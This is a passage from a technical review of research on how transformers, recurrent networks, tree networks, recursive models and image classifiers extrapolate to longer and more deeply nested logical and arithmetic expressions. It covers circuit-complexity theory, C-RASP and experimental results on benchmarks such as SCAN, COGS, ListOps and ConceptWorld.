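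In their transformer, each position carries a code for its node, a code for the node's parent and the distance from the root. One layer evaluates all the operators furthest from the root, which then act as leaves for the next layer. The running example, applied to the small green circle, would take four rounds:

| Round | Operators evaluated |
|---|---|
| 1 | circle AND large = false |
| 2 | NOT square = true; blue OR (circle AND large) = false |
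| 3 | red AND NOT square = false; NOT (blue OR …) = true |
| 4 | the main OR = true |

The number of layers therefore grows with the depth of the formula. But the position codes already contain the tree, whereas in most tests the network receives a string with brackets and has to work out which parts belong together.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) does without much of this help. It considers formulas in postfix notation, where each operator follows its operands, so "red AND NOT square" becomes "red square NOT AND". It proves that a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, can evaluate any such formula, including the chain of depth 999, if the number of repetitions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the formula's length. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) points out that this logarithm is only 16 to 20 for inputs of 64,000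 to a million tokens, the units of text that language models process.

### Recurrent networks and the order of reading

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. How much memory it needs depends on the order of the items. Consider ten pairs joined by OR:

(a₁ AND b₁) OR (a₂ AND b₂) OR … OR (a₁₀ AND b₁₀)

If the network reads each pair together, it only has to store whether any pair so far was true. If it reads all the a's before all the b's, it has to store every a, because any one of them could decide the answer later. With ten a's, that requires 2¹⁰ (1,024) different memory states. Yehudai and colleagues prove more generally that a bad reading order can force the hidden state to grow in proportion to the size of the tree.

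They also give an order that keeps the memory small. Operands come before their operator, and of an operator's two subformulas, the one that needs more memory comes first, while nothing else is in storage. If the two subformulas have memory ranks p and q, with p at least as large as q, the whole has rank

max(p, q + 1)

and a single attribute has rank 0. The rank never exceeds log n, and a five-layer recurrent network whose hidden state grows in proportion to log n can evaluate every binary tree in this order. Some growth is unavoidable, and the proof of this, unlike the limit on transformers, rests on no unproved assumption about complexity classes.

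The deeper of two formulas can have the lower memory rank. With eight attributes, the chain "a AND (b OR (c AND …))" has depth 7 and rank 1, while a balanced tree has depth 3 and rank 3. The chain is harder for the layer-by-layer transformer, and the balanced tree is harder for a recurrent network with a good input order. This is another reason to include both shapes in a test, since either one alone could favour one type of network.

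Some recurrent networks have the same limit as transformers. Simple linear designs such as Mamba, whose updates are easier to run in parallel, are also in TC⁰, according to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*.

### Chain of thought

With a chain of thought, a transformer can evaluate larger formulas without extra layers, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The longest path of computation runs through all the written tokens, so it grows with their number. This formalises the idea of using written text as a Turing machine's tape.

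Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer of constant width that evaluates arithmetic expressions of any length modulo a prime. At each step, it performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Yehudai and colleagues' two-layer transformer receives the expression's tree structure in its position codes and writes only the answer to each subproblem. By their count, an expression of 1,000 symbols takes about half a million tokens with the first method and 1,000 with the second.

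A chain of thought does not help in this way if its number of tokens grows only in proportion to log n, because the computation stays in TC⁰. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) also uses this fact to show a limit on finding paths in graphs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, evaluating every formula therefore takes more than O(log n) tokens. It is still unknown whether log-precision transformers need as many as n.

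Yehudai and colleagues compare the costs of the three methods for trees with n nodes and a depth of about log n. The entries below omit constant factors, and L is the number of layers:

| Method | Parameters | Total work | Time with unlimited parallel processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep transformer | L log² n | L n² log n | L |
| Recurrent network, from best to worst order | log² n to n² | n log n to n² | n |
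| Chain of thought | log² n | n² log² n | n |

For a balanced tree of 1,000 nodes, the deep transformer needs roughly 10 sequential steps and the other two need roughly 1,000. But the deep transformer needs more parameters as trees get deeper, unless it reuses its layers, while the chain of thought works with one small network for trees of all sizes. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

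Merrill and Sabharwal are more favourable to depth. They show that for regular languages and graph connectivity, the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically, whereas the number of chain-of-thought steps must grow faster than that and width must grow faster than any polynomial. This is compatible with the assessment by Yehudai and colleagues, who add up the total resources used rather than compare how fast each quantity must grow. Most deployed language models have a fixed number of layers but can generate more tokens, so of the three methods, only chain of thought requires no change of design.

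### Which rules training finds

All of these constructions set the network's parameters by hand. To predict what training will find, researchers have asked which tasks have simple solutions built from a transformer's own operations. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions match those operations, such as selecting positions that meet a condition and combining their contents. On the RASP account, a transformer trained on short inputs will extrapolate to longer ones if one short program solves the task at every length, without new instructions for each extra position. Checking whether any of several values is true meets this condition, because the same search works on five values or five hundred.

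This account doesn't define "simple". C-RASP, a more restricted language, provides a precise definition. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare such counts, and use the results as conditions for further counting. For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that transformers can extrapolate to longer inputs on every task in C-RASP. Experiments regularly find that transformers fail to do this on other tasks, but there is no general proof that they must.

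Until recently, there was no general method for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. Classical algebra breaks any finite-state device into a cascade of groups, which cycle through states, and flip-flops, which store the most recent "set" instruction. This does not help with C-RASP, which can express neither groups nor flip-flops but can count without limit, which no finite-state device can do. Yang and colleagues instead break devices into cascades of integer counters. Their procedure removes one counter at a time. The language is in C-RASP if nothing is left at the end, and is not if the procedure reaches a device that no further counter simplifies.

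The resulting class contains every language that a device can recognise without returning to a state it has left, as well as the language of correctly matched brackets up to any fixed depth. Yang and colleagues prove that all regular languages in C-RASP can be built from these bracket languages. C-RASP contains the language of strings made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not the similar-looking language of strings made from "ab" and "aabb".

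Applied to Boolean formulas, the theory gives some surprising predictions. Take the chain "((a AND b) OR c) AND d …" and read it from left to right with one running answer. "OR true" sets the answer to true, "AND false" sets it to false, and "OR false" and "AND true" leave it alone. The final answer depends on the last symbol that set it, so the chain is a flip-flop and lies outside C-RASP. In the mirror image, "a AND (b OR (c AND …))", the first decisive value fixes the answer for good, so a device can track it without returning to an earlier state. Two concepts with the same length, depth and operators can therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary:

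| Family of concepts | What decides the answer | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|
| a OR b OR c OR … | whether any value is true | yes |
| a AND (b OR (c AND …)) | the first decisive value | yes |
| ((a AND b) OR c) AND … | the last decisive value | no |
| an OR of any number of ANDs of any size | whether any group is all true | no |
| "an odd number of values are true" | whether the count is odd | no |

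The rule in the fourth row has a depth of only 2, but it lies outside C-RASP because the device has to discard the false values of one group when the next begins. This violates an algebraic condition that Yang and colleagues prove every regular language in C-RASP must meet. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules in the last three rows at every length if it reads each value together with its operator, but the theory predicts that one trained on short examples will fail on longer ones.

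### Testing the prediction

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the network had to output the current state of the device that recognises the language. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP but fell rapidly for the others, usually soon after length 50.

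For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the number of layers and other settings by accuracy on the longest test strings, and reported the best run in their main results. The successes therefore show that training can find a rule that extrapolates, but not that it usually does. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred despite this favourable selection. The networks had no position codes and relied on the left-to-right order of attention, so the match may be less close for models that use such codes.

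### Failures at greater depth

Formulas with unlimited nesting do not form a regular language, so the decision procedure does not apply to them. But C-RASP lies within TC⁰, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no C-RASP program evaluates all formulas. In that case, the C-RASP account predicts that a transformer that is trained on short formulas and answers directly will eventually fail on longer ones. This agrees with the pattern of poor extrapolation, such as the drop that Hupkes and colleagues found on longer string operations, but the account does not predict how soon the transformer will fail.

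Depth extrapolation tests usually go only a few levels past the training cutoff. Suppose a 12-layer transformer trains on formulas up to depth 4 and fails at depth 5. The circuit limit does not explain the failure, since transformers can evaluate formulas of bounded size. The C-RASP guarantee does not rule it out either, because it covers longer inputs from the same language, and adding depth-5 formulas changes the language. In bracket matching, the simplest case, a program that tracks four levels is correct on strings of any length up to that depth and fits all the training data, but fails at the fifth level. A program that tracks eight levels fits the same data equally well. Training may favour the program that is shorter to describe, an idea researchers have tested on networks trained from scratch.

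Experiments on learning have so far tested length more than depth. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the number of layers a transformer needed to learn hard regular languages closely matched the logarithmic growth in their theory. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, equations and two other problems. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked steps learned the tasks and also did well on longer inputs. Yehudai and colleagues list as open questions how training proceeds on tree-shaped problems and whether the solutions it finds work on trees of other shapes and sizes.

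## Networks trained from scratch on symbolic expressions

If a network starts from random parameters and learns only from formulas generated by a program, the experimenter knows every formula it has seen. If those formulas have at most four operators, any formula with five is certain to be longer than those in training. The experiments closest to the question of longer Boolean concepts took this approach with propositional logic, which combines true-or-false variables just as Boolean concepts combine attributes.

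### Relations between formulas

Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, gave networks pairs of formulas over six variables and had them identify which of seven relations held between the two formulas. The relations included equivalence, entailment in either direction, contradiction and independence. For example, "p" entails "p OR q", and "NOT (NOT p AND NOT q)" is equivalent to "p OR q". A program found each correct answer by checking every assignment of true and false to the variables.

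Comparing two formulas is harder than deciding whether a concept is true of one object, because the answer depends on both formulas in every possible case. Six variables allow 64 cases, so a formula can have any of 2⁶⁴ different meanings. Socher and colleagues had already shown in 2012 that a similar network could learn to evaluate formulas whose leaves are "true" or "false", but each partial result in that task is a single bit.

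Size in this experiment means the number of operators in the larger formula of a pair, counting each NOT. Bowman and colleagues trained on about 60,000 pairs with up to four operators and tested on pairs with up to 12. The longest possible training formula has five attribute mentions, and the longest possible test formula has 13. The researchers did not vary depth separately from size. They allowed each pair to use only four of the six variables, because the formulas in unrestricted pairs mostly used different variables and so were nearly always independent.

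Their two main networks took the shape of each formula's tree. Every variable and operator has its own list of numbers, and at each branching point one learned function merges two lists into one:

merged list = tanh(M × [left list, right list] + b)

M and b are learned, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The last merge produces one list for the whole formula, and another learned function compares the lists of the two formulas. This plain version is called a TreeRNN. A larger version, the TreeRNTN, also multiplies entries of the left list by entries of the right one. A third network, the baseline, adds up the lists for all the symbols, so it ignores their order.

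On held-out pairs of formulas with up to four operators, the TreeRNN scored above 98% and the TreeRNTN above 99%, while the baseline could not fit more than 67% of even its training data. Both tree networks became gradually less accurate as formulas grew beyond four operators. On the largest formulas, the TreeRNTN was still right more than half the time for every relation except equivalence, which occurred only once among them.

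A tree network applies the same function at every branching point, so its design does not change at the fifth operator. Small errors that accumulate up the tree would produce this kind of curve, and Bowman and colleagues described the learned rules as accurate but lossy. Limited storage is a less likely cause, because formulas over the same four variables have only 65,536 possible truth tables.

The TreeRNTN was more accurate than the TreeRNN on formulas below the size cutoff, but its accuracy declined faster on larger ones. Bowman and colleagues suspected that it had learned to interpret many small trees individually, which made a general way of combining parts less necessary. Its merging function had about eight times as many parameters as the TreeRNN's, and its training penalised large weights less, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

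### Reading the formula as a string

A tree network receives the structure of the formula for free. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, asked whether a network could discover that structure for itself. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. It read each formula from left to right, with the brackets as ordinary symbols. They compared it with the two earlier tree networks and a third that had LSTM-style gates, using three training sets:

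| Cutoff (operators) | Training pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62,000 |
| 4 | 90,000 |
| 6 | 160,000 |

The researchers decided in advance that a sudden fall just above the cutoff would suggest that a network relied on the particular structures in its training, and that a gradual decline would suggest it had learned a general rule. With a cutoff of 4, the LSTM lost 10 percentage points between four and five operators, while the worst tree network lost 4.4. With a cutoff of 6, the LSTM lost only 3 points at the boundary, and beyond it did better than the best tree network had done with a cutoff of 3.

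So a network without a built-in tree can learn to use nested structure, but it needs richer training data. It is unclear whether larger formulas or more examples helped, since both increased together. The LSTM also fitted its training data less well than the tree networks did (94.8% against more than 98% with the highest cutoff), so some of its lower accuracy on larger formulas is not due to extrapolation. The chance level is also high, because always choosing the most common relation scores just over 50%.

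Bowman and colleagues left out attention because they saw no reason for it to affect how well a network tracks a tree. Most later tests used transformers, which depend on attention, and the details of the transformer's design mattered a great deal.

### SCAN, COGS and avoidable failures

Two datasets, SCAN and COGS, shaped the debate after 2018. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced that year, networks translate commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In its length split, networks train on outputs of up to 22 actions and are tested on outputs of 24 to 48. The best recurrent network in the original paper scored about 21%. In COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, networks translate sentences into logical forms. Training sentences contain up to two levels of nested clauses or phrases, and some test sentences contain three to twelve. The networks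 in the original paper scored close to zero on these more deeply nested sentences.

SCAN's length split is a weak test of nesting, though many people took these scores as evidence that neural networks lack productivity. SCAN's grammar is not recursive and generates only 20,910 commands. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" is beyond the cutoff because "jump around left" takes eight actions and "thrice" repeats them to make 24. The difficulty is therefore writing a long answer, whereas a Boolean concept of any length has a one-word answer.

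A network ends its output with a special symbol. If it is trained only on outputs of up to 22 actions, it can learn to stop by the 22nd, which is one obstacle to producing longer outputs. In 2020, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues trained networks without the stop symbol and supplied the correct output length at test time. These networks did much better than ordinary ones on SCAN's length split.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that the original failures depended heavily on other routine choices in how the models were set up and trained. They gave transformers position codes based on the distance between two symbols, changed the scaling of the input embeddings, and kept training after accuracy on familiar data had levelled off. Accuracy rose from 50% to 85% on the long string operations of Hupkes and colleagues, and reached 100% on SCAN with the cutoff at 26 actions.

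On COGS, the same changes raised overall accuracy from 35% to 81%. Only two of the 21 kinds of test sentence involve deeper nesting, so a model can fail completely on depth and still have a high average. Moisio and colleagues left out these two kinds because of their unfamiliar variable names.

SCAN's length split is still difficult for some pretrained models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the correct output symbol by symbol. In their alternative, the model writes eight answers to each command, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One version rewards only exact matches, and the other gives partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern of repetition.

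| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct outputs | 11.9% | 18.4% |
| Reward for exact matches | 18.5% | 22.7% |
| Reward with partial credit | 23.4% | 21.8% |

The best Llama model matched 92% of the correct pattern on average, but a single wrong or missing action makes the whole answer wrong. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the models choose answers they could already produce. Given ten attempts per command, the imitation-trained Llama model found the right answer for 23.8% of commands, and the one trained with partial credit for 24.4%. Both models had extensive earlier training, so we can learn less from these results about the effects of a cutoff than from those of a network trained from scratch.

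### Long strings and deep strings

A network can handle very long expressions and still fail on a short nested one. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) trains a cellular automaton with only 18,658 parameters to decide whether a string such as "id + id * id" is a well-formed arithmetic expression. The automaton is a square grid with a row and a column for each symbol. Every cell repeatedly updates its numbers, using the same learned rule and only its immediate surroundings. One corner cell gives the answer once the grid stops changing. Longer strings receive more updates, so the computation is not limited to a fixed number of layers.

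Training strings had at most 12 symbols. The automaton was still 100% accurate on strings of 1,000 symbols, but none of the well-formed test strings had brackets. An expression without brackets is well formed if it alternates between "id" and operators, starting and ending with "id". A finite-state device could also have scored 100% by checking only this and rejecting every string with a bracket. The result is strong evidence that the automaton's procedure stays stable over long strings, but it does not support Wei's further claim that the automaton had gone beyond what a finite-state device can do.

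The same automaton failed on strings with two or more levels of nested brackets. Such strings could appear in training but were rare, because most short random expressions are flat. After Wei made about 30% of the training examples two to four levels deep, the same design handled up to ten levels in strings made only of nested brackets around one "id", and up to seven in strings that were both nested and long.

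Wei found the same pattern in transformers. The three smallest, with up to 58,401 parameters, fell to near-chance accuracy by length 50. The largest, with 165,953 parameters, was perfect on flat expressions of 1,000 symbols but scored 0% on "((id))". After training with more nested examples, it could handle seven levels, but its accuracy on flat strings of 1,000 symbols dropped to 75%. The automaton also became worse at length as it became better at depth. Wei suggests that this trade-off comes from the training procedure, because two such different designs show it. That is plausible, but both networks were small, and a larger one might have the capacity for both.

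Results on log-depth recurrent units, which are designed for long inputs, also show a difference between handling longer strings and handling deeper nesting. The network merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one list of numbers remains, so 1,000 symbols need only ten rounds. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) designed the merging function to be roughly associative, meaning that (a·b)·c and a·(b·c) give nearly the same result. They trained the network on 21 regular languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols. On strings of 41 to 500 symbols, its accuracy was 100% for 18 languages. For the other three, which required matching brackets up to 6, 8 or 12 levels deep, accuracy was 96% to 98.5%. It rose to at least 99.9% with longer training strings, probably because short ones contain too few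 examples of deep nesting.

The network did less well on ListOps, a task with nested operations on digits, such as "the largest of 3, 5 and (the smallest of 8 and 7)", which is 7. Training examples had 5 to 40 symbols, up to three levels of nesting and up to nine arguments per operation. The table gives accuracy on tests with up to 14 arguments, so the two columns for each range of lengths differ only in the maximum depth:

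| Network | All lengths, depth up to 3 | All lengths, depth up to 5 | 101–200 symbols, depth up to 3 | 101–200 symbols, depth up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIR-GRC (gated tree) | 79.1% | 51.6% | 66.4% | 38.8% |
| BBT-GRC (gated tree) | 79.1% | 53.1% | 67.7% | 41.4% |
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 69.7% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Transformer (ALiBi position scheme) | 63.3% | 41.7% | 46.4% | 25.8% |
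| LSTM | 62.7% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 38.9% |

Every network in the table scored between 12 and 28 points lower on expressions with two extra levels of nesting, even when the lengths stayed the same. The two older tree designs had the highest average accuracy. A bias towards associativity unsurprisingly helps less here, because the brackets mark groupings that matter. But Pert and colleagues found that encouraging associativity more strongly during training improved their network's ListOps scores, so the bias can still be useful. The merged list for half an expression can in principle describe an unfinished calculation that the other half will complete.

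### Training a network to write its steps

All the networks described so far had to answer directly, and more data does not reliably fix the resulting failures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that models trained only on questions and answers did very badly on new kinds of compound task, even after more than 10 million examples and with nearly perfect accuracy on familiar kinds. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation before it answers, but also gives it more chances to make mistakes. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* tested language models on nested propositional expressions and found that small errors spread from one step to the next, leading to wrong answers despite long chains of thought.

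One response is to show the model less text by solving each subproblem in a fresh context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) introduced recursive models, which work this way, in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They proved that every computable problem can be split recursively into parts that each need exponentially less visible text than one continuous chain of thought would. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues asked whether isolating subproblems also changes what a network learns.

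Their task is to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The recursive model works as follows:

1. It starts with the whole expression and writes a call for square(double(2)).
2. The call opens a new context that contains only square(double(2)). The same network, with the same parameters, reads it and writes a call for double(2).
3. A third context contains only double(2). The network returns 4, and this context closes.
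4. The second context receives the 4 and none of the work behind it. The network squares it to get 16, returns 6, and the second context closes.
5. The first context receives the 6, adds 1 and returns 7.

In ordinary chain of thought, the same calls and answers form one continuous text, and the network receives all the preceding text as input at every step. Yang and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on each format, using the same expressions and the same correct steps. On test expressions from the training distribution, the recursive model needed fewer training examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up.

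They then set a cutoff of 595 tokens on the length of the written-out calculation:

| Length relative to the cutoff | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

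Most answers are single digits, so guessing would score about 10%. In a separate test, training calculations had at most ten contexts open at once, and some test calculations had more than twice that many. Chain of thought became steadily less accurate as the number of open contexts grew, while the recursive model remained accurate.

The length comparison favours the recursive model. Both networks learned a separate code for each position, so the chain-of-thought network had only untrained codes past the end of the longest training calculation. The recursive model rarely had this problem, because its individual contexts stayed short. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% in the longest group, where some contexts were longer than any in training, but was 85.0% on the cases without such contexts. The chain-of-thought network might have done considerably better with position codes based on distance.

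The test of depth also differs from a test of more deeply nested concepts, because written expressions never had more than three levels of nesting, in training or in the test. The deep calculations came from functions that call themselves, such as one that adds 5, then 4, then 3, and so on. A Boolean concept with 20 levels of nesting would have to appear in full in the first context, which would be longer than any first context in training.

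*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) tested a related idea on Boolean expressions. One model finds a part that is ready to evaluate, such as "true AND false", and a second replaces it with its value. The two repeat this until only the answer is left. The method reduced the loss of accuracy on expressions deeper than those in training. As in a recursive model, each evaluation is a small and familiar problem, although the first model still has to search the whole expression for the next part to evaluate.

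### Why the shortest rule can be a shortcut

Yang and colleagues explain the advantage of isolation using description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in some fixed code. They consider an ideal learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If the intended rule takes k bits and there are n random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

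(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound on the error rate is about 0.7% at 95% confidence. The bound is nearly the same for a network that receives the whole text, because the intended rule is not much longer for that network. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can find the current subproblem in a full chain of thought and then apply the recursive model's rule, with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

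But the guarantee covers only the training distribution, where a shortcut works as well as the intended rule. A learner that prefers simple rules may therefore choose the shortcut and fail to extrapolate. Suppose a learner must accept strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four symbols. Only "01" and "0011" qualify. A rule that lists these two strings may be shorter than a rule that counts, so the ideal learner may choose the list and then reject "000111".

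Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a shortcut must depend on irrelevant context. If the rule a network learns from full texts is shorter than the shortest rule that fits the same data using the current subproblem alone, then the network continues some subproblem correctly inside a training text but wrongly when it sees that subproblem by itself. If there were no such subproblem, the learned rule would still fit all the training data when given only the subproblems. It would then be a rule that uses the subproblem alone, yet be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction.

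A recursive model cannot make this kind of mistake, because it evaluates each subproblem without the surrounding text in its context. If it has learned to evaluate "circle AND large" this way, it will give the same answer whether the call came from a concept of depth 3 or depth 30. It may still be wrong on subproblems that did not occur in training.

Real training is not a search for the shortest rule, and nobody can measure the description length of what a large transformer has learned. Yang and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts and checked whether networks used them. In one case the expression had the form

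add(square(square(Z)), Y)

where Z is a long calculation with result z. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 2, for example, squaring twice gives 16, which becomes 6, and Y is also 6, so the sum is 12 and the answer is 2. A network that sees the full text can simply copy the 2 that Z returned. In the test, Y changed. With Y = 3, the correct answer is 9, but the shortcut still gives 2.

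The chain-of-thought network scored 100% on held-out examples like those in training and 7% on the test, where it gave the shortcut answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model scored 87.3% on the same test. Across six such constructions, test accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7% for the chain-of-thought network and from 86% to 99.7% for the recursive model. In most of them the shortcut was a value or a combination of values from inside the calculation, and in one it was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position.

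These results are better evidence for the theory than the length table because the errors match a specific prediction. They also show that a model can be perfectly accurate below a cutoff while using a rule that is useless elsewhere. But the researchers chose shortcuts that would be hidden from the recursive model when it saw each subproblem in isolation, and excluded versions in which it could still learn the same shortcut. They also supplied the correct division into subproblems. The brackets in a Boolean concept provide such a division, but a system that had to invent its own could still divide the problem incorrectly.

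### Building an expression instead of evaluating it

In the number puzzle Countdown, the expression is the answer. From 4, 3, 2 and 2, for instance, one can reach 16 by writing 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used reinforcement learning to train pretrained Qwen-2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers, and tested them on five and six. They counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct:

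| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The models clearly did better beyond the cutoff of four numbers than they would have if they had only memorised solutions. The decline is hard to interpret, though, because larger puzzles also require more searching. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions and six can form about 31 million, counting every order, grouping and choice of operators, although many are equivalent.

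Park and colleagues controlled their training data with unusual care. A generator that picks random trees and operators can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so easy patterns dominate. Park and colleagues instead chose the pattern first and then the numbers, which made the patterns about equally common. In one experiment, they also removed A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from training, and the smallest model still learned to use those patterns correctly.

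For expressions with four numbers, accuracy depended on the shape of the tree. When the main operation was division, the smallest model's solutions were correct 88% of the time if both sides had two numbers, 77% if the left side had three, and 61% if the right side had three. The researchers attribute the last figure to the need to look ahead, because the model must write "A ÷" before it has built the complicated part that follows. The gap was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, and with subtraction it slightly reversed. The gap disappeared when they trained on worked examples instead of rewards, so the difficulty depends as much on the training method as on the expression.

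The theory of C-RASP predicts the opposite order for evaluation, with chains that nest to the right easier to extend, so the same tree can be easy to evaluate but hard to produce.

### What control over the training data settles

Training a network from scratch gives experimenters full control, so they can change one factor and observe the effect. Wei added nested examples without changing the automaton's design, so the gain in depth must have come from the data. Yang and colleagues broke the link between a planted shortcut and the answer, and could then tell which rule the network had learned. Researchers could not draw either conclusion about a model whose earlier training is largely unknown.

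Even with full control, a success is more informative than a failure. If a network extrapolates, its design and training data are sufficient for the rule, at least over the range tested, whereas a failure shows only that one combination of design and training data was not enough. Different position codes turned failures on SCAN into successes, and Wei's transformers needed somewhere between 58,000 and 166,000 parameters before they could handle long flat strings. Current language models are many thousands of times larger, so a failure in such a small network is weak evidence about them.

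Toy languages also remove problems that a practical system would face. Their brackets show which parts of an expression belong together, whereas "not red or large" in English can mean either "(not red) or large" or "not (red or large)". They have only a handful of operators, each with a fixed meaning. Attributes are given as symbols, so a network that evaluates "red AND NOT square" perfectly may still not recognise a red object in a picture. The networks are also usually trained on a single task. More varied training might encourage more general rules, which is the idea behind meta-learning, where a network is trained on a stream of different tasks.

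## Inferring and communicating concepts from example images

In the experiments with symbols, the network receives each attribute or truth value directly. With pictures, it has to recognise attributes, such as an object's colour, for itself. In some picture experiments, it must also infer the concept from scenes that fit it and scenes that don't. A wrong answer on a long concept may then come from poor vision or a sensible guess at the wrong rule, rather than from the concept's length.

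### Longer rows of squares

*A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConceptWorld, a program that turns logical definitions into 32-by-32-pixel images. Definitions can build on earlier ones, so "red square" can become part of "row of red squares". In one test, each image contained a horizontal row of small squares, and the network had to classify the row as all red, all blue or mixed. Training rows were one or two squares long, and test rows were three, five or seven squares long.

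The researchers compared five designs of similar size. An MLP processes all the pixels together, a CNN scans the image with small filters, and ResNet is a deeper kind of CNN. WReN and PrediNet have extra parts for computing relations between regions of the image. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (of the images given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the images that should have a label, the share that get it).

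| Network | Mixed, 3 squares | Mixed, 5 squares | Mixed, 7 squares | One colour, 7 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained on photographs | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| ResNet, not pretrained | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| WReN | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| PrediNet | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| MLP | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last column looks better than it is. Suppose a network classifies every one-colour row correctly but splits the mixed rows evenly between "all red" and "all blue". The three classes are equally common, so its recall for each colour is 1 and its precision is 2/3, which gives

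F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

This is exactly the MLP's score. The scores for mixed rows are therefore more informative, and they fell with length for every network.

A row of any length is mixed if it contains both red and blue, so the rule extends easily to longer rows and doesn't require storing partial results. But every mixed row in training had one red and one blue square, so "half red and half blue" fitted the training data equally well. No row of three, five or seven squares can be half and half, and a row of seven can have six red squares and one blue. A network with this shortcut would do worse as rows became longer and more lopsided. The test did not require a recursive rule, although Klinger and colleagues are right that the networks had not learned one. Pretraining on photographs raised ResNet's score on the longest mixed rows from 0.51 to 0.65, so better visual features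 can also reduce the drop in performance on longer rows.

A harder test used still images based on Box-World, a game in which a player opens locks with keys to reach a gem. Keys, locks and the gem are small coloured squares. A lock has the same colour as the key that opens it, and the object it secures appears directly to its left. The network had to distinguish complete paths to the gem, broken paths and single squares. It trained on paths with one or two locks and was tested on paths with three and five.

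Most networks still recognised single squares, but none did well on the paths. Every network's average F1 score over the "complete" and "broken" classes was below 0.5 at both lengths, worse than guessing between the two with a coin flip. WReN had the best average at three locks (0.48), but at five it mistook most broken paths for complete ones. The published tables have no scores for new paths with one or two locks, so it is unclear whether the networks had learned to follow a path at all.

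### A new part at a familiar length

Klinger and colleagues also kept the length fixed and changed the objects. They used pentominoes, shapes made of five adjoining cells. One label covered red squares and F-shaped pentominoes, and another covered blue squares and Z-shaped ones. The networks trained on these objects singly and on pairs of squares, which had three further labels: both of the first type, both of the second, or one of each. In the test, pentominoes replaced one or both squares in a pair. These are the average F1 scores over the three kinds of pair:

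| Network | One square replaced | Both squares replaced |
|---|---|---|
| PrediNet | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| WReN | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| MLP | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| CNN | 0.09 | 0 |
| ResNet, pretrained | 0.09 | 0.00 |

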